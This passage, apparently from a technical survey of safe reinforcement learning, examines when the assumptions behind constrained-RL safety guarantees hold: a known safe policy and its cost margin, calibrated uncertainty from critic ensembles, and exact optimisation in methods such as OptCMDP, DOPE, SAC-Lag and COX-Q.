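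The assumption of a known safe policy is easier to meet in some tasks than in others. An Ant that stands still incurs no cost, so its margin is the full 25. A car in moving traffic has no such simple option, so developers would have to obtain a safe policy and an estimate of its cost from a simulator or recorded data, as they do for SOOPER. If they overestimate the margin, the guarantee no longer holds.

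Calibrated uncertainty is the hardest condition to satisfy. The proofs require intervals that contain all the true values at once with a stated probability. The spread of an ensemble of critics does not guarantee this, because it leaves out errors that all the critics share. CAL's margin of half a standard deviation worked well in experiments, but it does not correspond to any known probability of safety.

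OptCMDP, OptPess-LP, DOPE and SBSRL solve an optimisation problem before each episode, and their proofs assume that the solution is exact. SAC-Lag changes its policy by small gradient steps, and COX-Q then shifts individual actions under a bound that covers only one step at a time. Even with a valid upper bound on cost, the policy controlling the robot at a given moment may not satisfy the constraint.
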